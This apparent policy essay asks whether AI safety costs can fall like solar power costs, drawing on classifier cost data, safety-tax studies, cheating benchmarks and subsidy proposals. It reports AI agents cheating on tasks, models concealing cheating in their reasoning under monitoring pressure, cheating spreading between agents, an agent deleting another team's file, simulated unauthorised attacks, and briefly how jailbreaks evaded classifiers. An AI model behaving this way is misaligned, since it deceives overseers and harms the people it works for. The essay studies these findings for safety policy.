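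*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study in which models got worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy it tested was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, such as those from before and after the training, but a slight loss in performance remained.

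The problem returned with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that later safety training restored its safety but made its reasoning worse. The study used two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also reduced its capability more.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) gives a formal definition of this loss:

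safety tax = J(θ0) − J(θ), or zero if the result is negative

J is the model's reasoning performance, and θ0 and θ are its parameters before and after safety training. If a model solves 70% of a set of problems before the training and 66% after, the tax is four percentage points. This definition leaves out the computing and staff time the training required. It also records an improvement as zero, so it can't show a negative tax.

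Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the loss. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one group froze the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training, and another found that examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. *SAVeR$^2$* selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for results that a program can check. These are signs of progress, but they can't be combined to measure how the loss has changed over time, because losing four points on one model's mathematics test is not the same as losing four points on another model's programming test.

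Some of the capability that models appear to lose to safeguards may not be a real loss. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, which included searching the internet for published solutions. A safeguard that stopped all cheating could therefore lower the average score by up to about 15 percentage points without making the models less capable.

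### What Anthropic's classifiers cost to run

The clearest fall in cost comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, extra AI models that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported in January that its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They also raised the share of conversations in which the model refused a request by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. According to Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the version people had spent thousands of hours attacking was a prototype that refused far more requests and needed more computing. The version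 with the figures above was about as robust in automated tests.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of the old system with three newer ones. Anthropic paid people to attack each system, and an attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Share of real requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
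|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Checks answers together with questions | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Adds a cheaper first check | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Attackers had learned to get past the old system by spreading a dangerous request through harmless text or by having the model answer in riddles and code words. Checking each answer together with its question made these tricks easier to spot but raised the cost by half.

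The researchers then added a smaller classifier that checked all traffic and passed only about 10% of it to the larger one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Updating the larger classifier alone would have cut it by a factor of 3, so much of the saving came from general progress in AI and software.

The final system replaces the first check with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already calculates while writing its answer. For one 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second check, which reduces the total computation by another factor of eight.

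If the old system added 23.7% to running costs, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is consistent with the extra cost of about 1% that Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports.

Measured like for like, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues instead compare the new rate with the 0.38% published in 2025, which makes the fall look larger, at 87%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

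The evidence that the final system is safer is also weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. If it were no safer than the old one, there would still be about a 15% chance of attackers finding at most one vulnerability in that many attempts. The systems also guarded different models. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions for either of the last two systems. However, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier of the two, using automated tools and considerable effort.

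### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Developers can also check a reasoning model by reading the steps it writes before it answers (its chain of thought). In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, researchers used a second model to read these steps during training and penalised signs of cheating. A little of this training made the models more capable and better behaved, which is a negative tax, but with too much, they still cheated at a significant rate and stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

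The researchers concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", which means giving up some improvement in a model by not training strongly against what they see in its chain of thought. In exchange, developers can still check the model's reasoning. That benefit is hard to see in a product, and a competitor that ignores the advice may have a model that looks better behaved.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues developed tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. They found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore sometimes replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, is similarly capable and is easier to monitor, but must pay for the extra computing. OpenAI has released many of the tests, so other developers could measure the same property, and has added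 results for several older models to those models' safety reports.

### Do these figures form a learning curve?

Anthropic's figures show a large fall in cost, but we can't tell from them whether it follows Wright's law. Plotting an experience curve requires a unit and a count of the units made so far. For classifiers, the unit could be one conversation checked, and cumulative production could be the total number checked.

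The classifiers' computing cost fell by 96.5%. If the cumulative number of conversations doubled three times in that period, the learning rate would be 67%; if it doubled ten times, 28%. For the rate to be 20%, as is often found for solar panels and batteries, the number would have had to grow about 33,000-fold. The evidence from this one technique at one company is therefore consistent with almost any learning rate.

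It's also doubtful that checking more conversations caused the fall. Anthropic redesigned the system, used newer models and reused calculations that the main model was already making. In the terms used for solar panels, nearly all of this is research or progress from elsewhere. Using the system may still have helped, because real traffic shows which harmless requests a classifier wrongly blocks, and attacks show what it misses. But a company can copy a finished classifier almost for free instead of having to manufacture each one like a solar panel.

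Other units also have problems. Counting each model that goes through safety training would give only a small number of very different products. Counting hours of safety research would measure developers' effort rather than the safety it produced.

A watt of solar capacity means the same thing in 2026 as it did in 1980 because the standard test uses the same light. But AI safety tests change because attackers learn. The old classifiers became less protective once people discovered how to hide requests in harmless text, even though the software hadn't changed.

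### Comparing how often models cheat

Some safety properties are easier to compare. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents (models that can take actions, such as running programs and editing files) cheat on ordinary tasks. The published score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models.

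*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
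| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The larger gaps are far too big to be due to chance, although the smaller ones may be. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. OpenAI's cheaper model, Sol, does almost as well as Astra, so customers can get a low rate without buying the most expensive model. But the tracker doesn't show what OpenAI spent to achieve that rate. To measure the tax, researchers would need to know the cost of lowering the rate from, say, 8% to 1% in the same model.

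A good score on one property is also weak evidence of good scores on the others. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document. Adding the scores would require judging how much cheating is as bad as one successful attack.

The cheating rate also depends on how people use the agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer could buy a model with a low cheating rate and still see a lot of cheating once hundreds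 of copies work together.

Telling models not to cheat costs almost nothing, and Kouremetis tested how well it works. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more. Some models also switched from searching the web to probing the test system.

### Why stronger models may need more protection

Even a constant cheating rate can become more dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that more capable models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more harm, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A rough measure of the damage is:

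expected harm = number of runs × share with cheating × average harm per case

If a model cheats in 1% of a million runs and does $10 of damage each time, the total damage is $100,000. If its successor cheats half as often but does $100 of damage each time, the total is $500,000. The successor would look twice as safe on a test that measures only how often models cheat, even though it does five times as much damage.

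The formula also assumes that researchers notice the cheating. AISI uses an AI monitor to detect it and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. A fall in the measured rate could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better.

Jailbreaks pose a similar problem. Those that get past classifiers often make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that one jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. If a stronger model normally scored 95% and the milder jailbreak cut its score by the same proportion, it would still score about 63%. A classifier that let through the same share of jailbreaks would then leak more useful information.

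Newer models aren't always safer before safeguards are added. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such behaviour, so the result doesn't show how the complete product would behave. Developers may need better safeguards just to keep risk at the same level, and spending on them would hide some of the progress in making each safeguard cheaper.

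### Techniques that do not exist yet

The falling costs are for techniques that work reasonably well on current systems. Askell and colleagues noted in 2021 that some researchers expect extremely capable AI to pose a different kind of alignment problem. If those researchers are right, developers may need methods that nobody has invented, such as a reliable way to check the goals of a system that understands its work much better than its overseers do.

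The buy-down formula starts from the cost of an early unit that works, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of a method that hasn't been invented, such as a way of checking an AI system's goals. The problem is milder for fusion, because engineers can at least estimate the cost of a plant's magnets and lasers. Nobody yet knows what the AI method would consist of.

Averaging the cost of today's safety techniques would also leave out the problems that researchers have tried and failed to solve, which is the same mistake as judging energy policy only by solar panels and batteries. In the worst case described on LessWrong, making a system safe would mean giving up all of its performance. A developer would then have to deploy an unsafe system or none at all, and the tax would be the system's full potential value.

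## Could policy make safe AI cheap in the same way?

Some people who work on AI safety hope that safe methods will become cheap the way solar panels did. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, a post from the company AE Studio written after the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, predicts that early investment will bring down the cost of safety as it did the cost of solar power. It suggests incentives modelled on feed-in tariffs. *Building technology to drive AI governance*, a post from Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, applies Wright's law to the narrower goal of making it cheap to test AI systems and check what they do.

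Neither post sets out the argument step by step. A complete version needs four things to be true:

1. Safe methods cost developers more than unsafe ones.
2. Paying developers to use safe methods makes those methods cheaper.
3. Once safety costs nothing extra, all developers adopt it.
4. This happens before AI causes serious harm.

The AE Studio post partly denies that safety costs more. It lists ten papers in which methods it counts as alignment also made models perform better. Developers already have a commercial reason to adopt such methods, so a subsidy would mostly pay them for something they were going to do. The case for subsidies therefore depends on safety methods that still cost extra.

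### AI counterparts of energy policies

| Energy policy | AI counterpart | Closest example so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-in tariff | A fixed payment whenever a developer uses a safety method | Proposals only |
| Government purchasing | Safety conditions in public contracts | American federal contract clause, October 2026 |
| Advance purchase commitment | A promise to pay for a specified safety result | A 2024 proposal for the EU |
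| Research grants | Public money for safety research | New York's $55 million AI research centre, though it isn't only for safety |
| Cheap land and credit for factories | Subsidised computing or testing | Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models at public expense |
| Sales quotas | A legal duty to meet a safety standard | State laws on reporting and audits |
| A price on emissions | A tax on AI, or fines for harm | Fines under the state laws |

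The American government recently added safety terms to its purchasing rules. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of federal purchasing. The clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, lets officials test a language model for safety, among other things, and suspend its use at any time. A contractor must tell the government within seven days if a change significantly weakens the model's safeguards. The government doesn't pay more under the clause for a safer model, so it is closer to a minimum standard than to a feed-in tariff.

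Government buyers can also discourage safeguards. A March 2026 draft of the clause would have barred contractors from refusing requests on the basis of company policy, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The GSA had just removed Anthropic from its contract programmes, after the president and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk (Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026). By June the GSA had dropped its demand to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026), but the final clause still overrides conflicting company policies (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). The Pentagon's purchasing guidance promotes "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*,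 2026). Developers who want these contracts may work on those goals instead of preventing accidents, much as China's bonus for energy-dense batteries led carmakers away from the cheapest chemistry.

In an advance purchase commitment, funders promise a market for a product that doesn't exist yet or that few people can afford. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for low-income countries. The money topped up the price of early doses that met set standards. By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to the Center for Global Development. Few similar schemes have followed, because they are expensive and slow to design, and few institutions can run them.

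Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024), in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, propose something similar for AI. The EU would set a series of safety targets, such as a level of factual accuracy, and pay a fixed reward to the first developer to reach each one. The winning model would also have to perform well at other tasks, so that a developer couldn't win with a system that is safe only because it produces nothing.

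To avoid paying too much, officials would ask each developer for the smallest reward that would make it compete and how much it would pay for AI chips. They would then offer each developer chips at the price given by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated its costs would tend to be offered a higher price, because companies that really need larger rewards probably value chips more. Germany had no such check when panel prices fell faster than its tariffs. But there are few large AI developers, and Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that these companies might collude.

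Unlike a feed-in tariff, this reward pays for a success only once. It could lead to a new method, but it wouldn't pay developers to keep using the method while its cost falls. Even such rewards are unusual in AI safety. *Pulling on AI safety with money* notes that most philanthropists fund people and organisations in advance instead of paying for results.

In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution to alignment precisely enough for a technical prize, and suggests that a panel of researchers could judge the entries instead. Hardware is easier to specify, and Delaney mentions an advance commitment to buy devices that would let data centres run finished models but not train new ones.

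New York and Illinois have imposed legal requirements on AI developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety plan. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed a law that will require yearly independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026).

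These laws mainly require developers to disclose what they do. They don't require a particular safety method, whereas California's vehicle mandate required a share of cars to be electric. The fines are also small. Even if New York could fine a developer for skipping a safeguard, a $1 million fine is far less than the $40 million a year that the safeguard in the earlier example would cost by adding 1% to running costs. European carmakers, by contrast, faced fines that grew with every car they sold.

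A tax could grow with a developer's sales in the same way. But *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI is hard to measure and to link to specific harms, and that companies may treat a tax as a fee and carry on as before. A carbon price avoids much of this difficulty because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever power plant emits it.

### Subsidies compared with fines

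Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, compares these policies in an economic model. One developer sells access to its AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The businesses lose money when the chatbot makes mistakes, for example by giving bad legal advice. Both the developer and the businesses can pay for more safety training. A business's cost for each unit it sells is:

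cost = *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*

Here *n* is the amount of useful safety data, *b* is the cost of mistakes before any extra training, *β* measures how quickly more data reduces that cost, and *a* covers everything else.

The second term has the same form as Wright's law, with safety data in place of cumulative production. But the price of the data stays the same however much people buy. Suppose *β* is 0.5 and the government pays half the cost of the businesses' safety data. If the businesses were already buying some, the total amount of data rises by 59% and mistakes cost 21% less. When the subsidy ends, the amount of data and the cost of mistakes return to their old levels. Solar subsidies had a lasting effect because panels stayed cheap after the payments stopped.

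The developer in Tsoy's model may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of the benefit, just as CATL received only part of the benefit of its battery experience. Fines and minimum standards also improve safety in the model and don't need public money, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. The model covers everyday mistakes, not catastrophes, and assumes that regulators can enforce rules perfectly.

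### Would wider use make safety cheaper?

Testing is the most promising place to look for learning from use. According to the Transluce post, METR, which evaluates AI models, often spends months of staff time on one set of tests. People have to do the tasks themselves for comparison, run many trials and work out why an AI agent failed. Transluce makes a tool called Docent that speeds up this analysis, and reports that working with many users has made it cheaper and better. Transluce gives no figures, so nobody can calculate a learning rate, but the explanation that each customer's problems reveal faults it can fix for everyone is plausible.

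The Illinois audits could provide regular customers for such tools. But they apply only to the largest developers, so the market may be too small to lower costs much, as was the case with Germany's "1,000 roofs" programme.

Most other safety methods are software or ways of training a model, which companies can copy cheaply. Paying 1,000 companies to use such a method may therefore teach the industry little more than paying ten.

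If a good safety method is cheap to copy, it could spread much faster than solar panels did. But cheap copying also gives each developer a reason to wait for a competitor to pay for the research. Countries had a similar reason to wait with solar, but a country that bought panels early at least got electricity from them.

Free-riding may still be a smaller problem in AI, because a few developers serve much of the market, so each would get a substantial share of the benefit. Anthropic has already developed cheaper classifiers and published how they work. If developers want to keep a method secret, governments can make publication a condition of payment. Rehse and colleagues suggest that the EU could require the winners of its rewards to release their models openly.

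AI models also change much more than solar panels did. Manufacturers redesigned the solar cell several times, but the electricity it produced did the same job. A safety method has to work on each new model, and stronger models may be harder to make safe. *Safety tax functions* argues that the extra cost of safety will typically peak at some middle level of capability, which developers have to pass through to reach higher levels. If experience makes a method 20% cheaper by the time the next model arrives, but that model needs 50% more of it, the total cost rises by 20%.

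Methods that fit easily into normal training have the best chance of carrying over. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding synthetic text to the data used in a model's first stage of training. This needed no new algorithm and only marginally affected the model's general abilities. A developer could therefore repeat it for each new model, but would still have to check that it worked.

### Measuring what the money buys

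A feed-in tariff is easy to administer because a meter counts the electricity. Safety has no equivalent measure, so AI developers could collect a subsidy for a model that only looks safe. Rehse and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a model avoids certain words. Developers could pass it by training the model to avoid those words, even if it still produced harmful content. Solar developers in Spain got around a much simpler rule by splitting large solar farms into small ones to earn a higher tariff.

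A subsidy might also pay for ordinary product development labeled as safety work. A commenter on the AE Studio post asked whether governments could tell the two apart. That would be difficult, since several of the post's ten examples mainly improved models' results in mathematics or planning.

Rehse and colleagues reply that imperfect measures of performance have been good enough to guide huge investments in AI. They also propose having many independent testers try to make a model misbehave, which is harder for a developer to prepare for than a fixed test. This should work reasonably well for common faults, but a government that relies on a bad measure of safety may find out only after a rare and serious failure. Investors who rely on a bad measure of performance find out when customers don't buy the product, and buyers of early solar panels learned within two years that the panels wore out.

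*Building technology to drive AI governance*, a Transluce post, recommends improving the measurements first. Oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space, and operators now repair major leaks within days of detection. Public scores for deception or flattery could put similar pressure on AI developers. Unlike a methane leak, however, an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the post warned that a model's explanation of a decision is just more generated text and may not show how the model reached that decision.

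New rules won't necessarily give buyers better information. New York will collect reports of serious incidents, but Bot Mutiny points out that those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A company choosing between two AI models therefore can't use a public records request to find out which developer has had more incidents.

### The alternative gets cheaper too

American companies' use of Chinese AI shows how much price matters. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee published an investigation into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They concluded that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

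Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one model would take six months. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers.

A Chinese model isn't necessarily unsafe, and running it on American servers reduces the risk to customers' data. But developers of safer models have to compete with prices like these. In the solar buy-down example, halving the competitor's price raised the cost of the subsidy programme almost fivefold. According to the House report, Chinese state funds and subsidised computing help developers keep operating at a heavy loss. If that is right, industrial policy is already making AI cheaper, whether or not the AI is safe.

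Some people would want an unsafe system even if safety were free. A power company has no use for pollution, so it will switch to clean electricity if that costs less, but a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to switch to a model that refuses. The House report says that removing the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model made by the Chinese company Zhipu takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Cheap safety methods can therefore do more to prevent accidents than to prevent deliberate misuse.

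Universal adoption may be unnecessary if only a few developers can build the most dangerous systems. But their lead can be short. According to the House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been too dangerous for general release.

Safety incentives can also speed up a race between developers. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that discovers a dangerous capability and can warn others about it. The warning helps people prepare, but a competitor may take it as a sign that the developer is making progress and invest sooner. In the model, a larger reward for warnings can produce more warnings and make each one more likely to trigger faster development. A reward reduces the risk of accidents only if the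 developer itself would lose little from an accident, and even then the reward can be too large. The result is theoretical, but it points to a real difference from solar power, where governments needed competitors to build factories sooner.

Subsidised computing has a similar problem, because developers can use it to make models more capable as well as safer. If more capable models are much harder to make safe, the overall risk may rise. The AE Studio post proposes that data centres on federal land reserve a share of their computing for alignment research. That would help only if officials could stop developers from counting work they would have done anyway towards that share.

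### Is there enough time?

Solar modules took about 50 years to fall from $100 a watt to 11 cents. Even after Germany introduced its generous tariff in 2000, they took 12 years to reach a manufacturing cost of about a dollar a watt. A commenter on the AE Studio post objected that the proposal wrongly assumes nobody will build an unaligned superintelligent system soon. The reply was that there might be enough time and the approach was worth trying.

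Software can improve much faster than factories. Anthropic cut the computation its classifiers use by 96.5% in about a year. Governments may move more slowly. The vaccine commitment took years to show results, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. A subsidy that takes three years to design could pay for methods suited to obsolete models.

The AE Studio post suggests speeding up safety research by having AI agents do much of it, and argues that this would be worthwhile even if only about 1% of their output were useful. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how hard the output is to check. If a researcher needs an hour to judge each result, finding a useful one takes about 100 hours.

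A legal requirement can work before costs fall, which is an advantage when time is short. Lower costs can still help by reducing opposition to the requirement. The Transluce post gives the example of pasteurised milk. Subsidised milk depots first demonstrated a market, commercial investment then lowered the cost, and governments eventually made pasteurisation compulsory.

### Where the comparison works best

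The best evidence for the proposal is the spread of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers developed it as an alignment technique, and nearly all leading developers now use it or a version in which an AI model provides the feedback. As the AE Studio post points out, they do so because it makes their products better, whether or not they care about alignment.

Businesses that use AI also pay for reliability. In Tsoy's model, they spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because a business whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes can take customers from its competitors. The AI developer can then charge more for a safer system.

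This supports the claim that developers adopt safety methods that help them compete. It doesn't show that subsidies make safety cheaper, because human-feedback training became standard without a comparable subsidy. That training is more like the laptop battery, which improved because people wanted lighter computers. Carmakers and governments later built on that progress.

Policy might do something similar for safety methods that customers are just beginning to want. The Transluce post says that most customers currently ask for tests for offensive language, false statements and compliance with rules. Demand for harder tests, such as whether an agent behaves deceptively over a long task, is only beginning to grow. Paying for those harder tests now could help companies improve them before many customers need them. But the AE Studio post concedes that methods which improve today's products are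 very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems.

### Solar panels or nuclear plants?

In an interview with Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Malhotra and Schmidt argue that simple, standardised technologies get cheaper fastest. Nobody has measured comparable learning rates for AI safety methods, so the matches below are judgements based on how each method works and who wants it.

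| Safety method | Closest energy technology | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of AI agents | Solar panels | Many customers can run similar tests repeatedly |
| Devices that restrict data centres to running models | Solar panels | Factories could make many identical units |
| Training on human feedback | Laptop batteries | Customers wanted the benefits for other reasons |
| Classifiers that block dangerous answers | Carbon capture | They add to running costs, though that cost has fallen quickly |
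| Expert investigation of one advanced model | Nuclear plants | Each model is different and needs months of skilled work |
| Checking the goals of a system that understands more than its overseers | Fusion | Nobody has a reliable method yet |

Automated tests and data-centre devices are the best candidates for subsidised purchases, because companies could sell many similar units and learn from each customer. The law would still have to require the devices, since few data-centre owners would choose to restrict what they can do. Research grants or rewards make more sense for methods that nobody has invented yet.

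Expert investigations could become more expensive if the rules keep changing, as half-built American reactors did after the Three Mile Island accident. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that New York is already considering a second RAISE Act, which would require audits by state-licensed auditors. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the separate laws in California, New York and Illinois. If the states agreed on common tests before the Illinois audits begin, auditors could repeat much of the same work for each state instead of preparing a different investigation.

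Even then, each new model would probably need some original work. A government might reasonably pay for that work if it reveals dangers that cheap tests miss, but should budget for a price that stays high.
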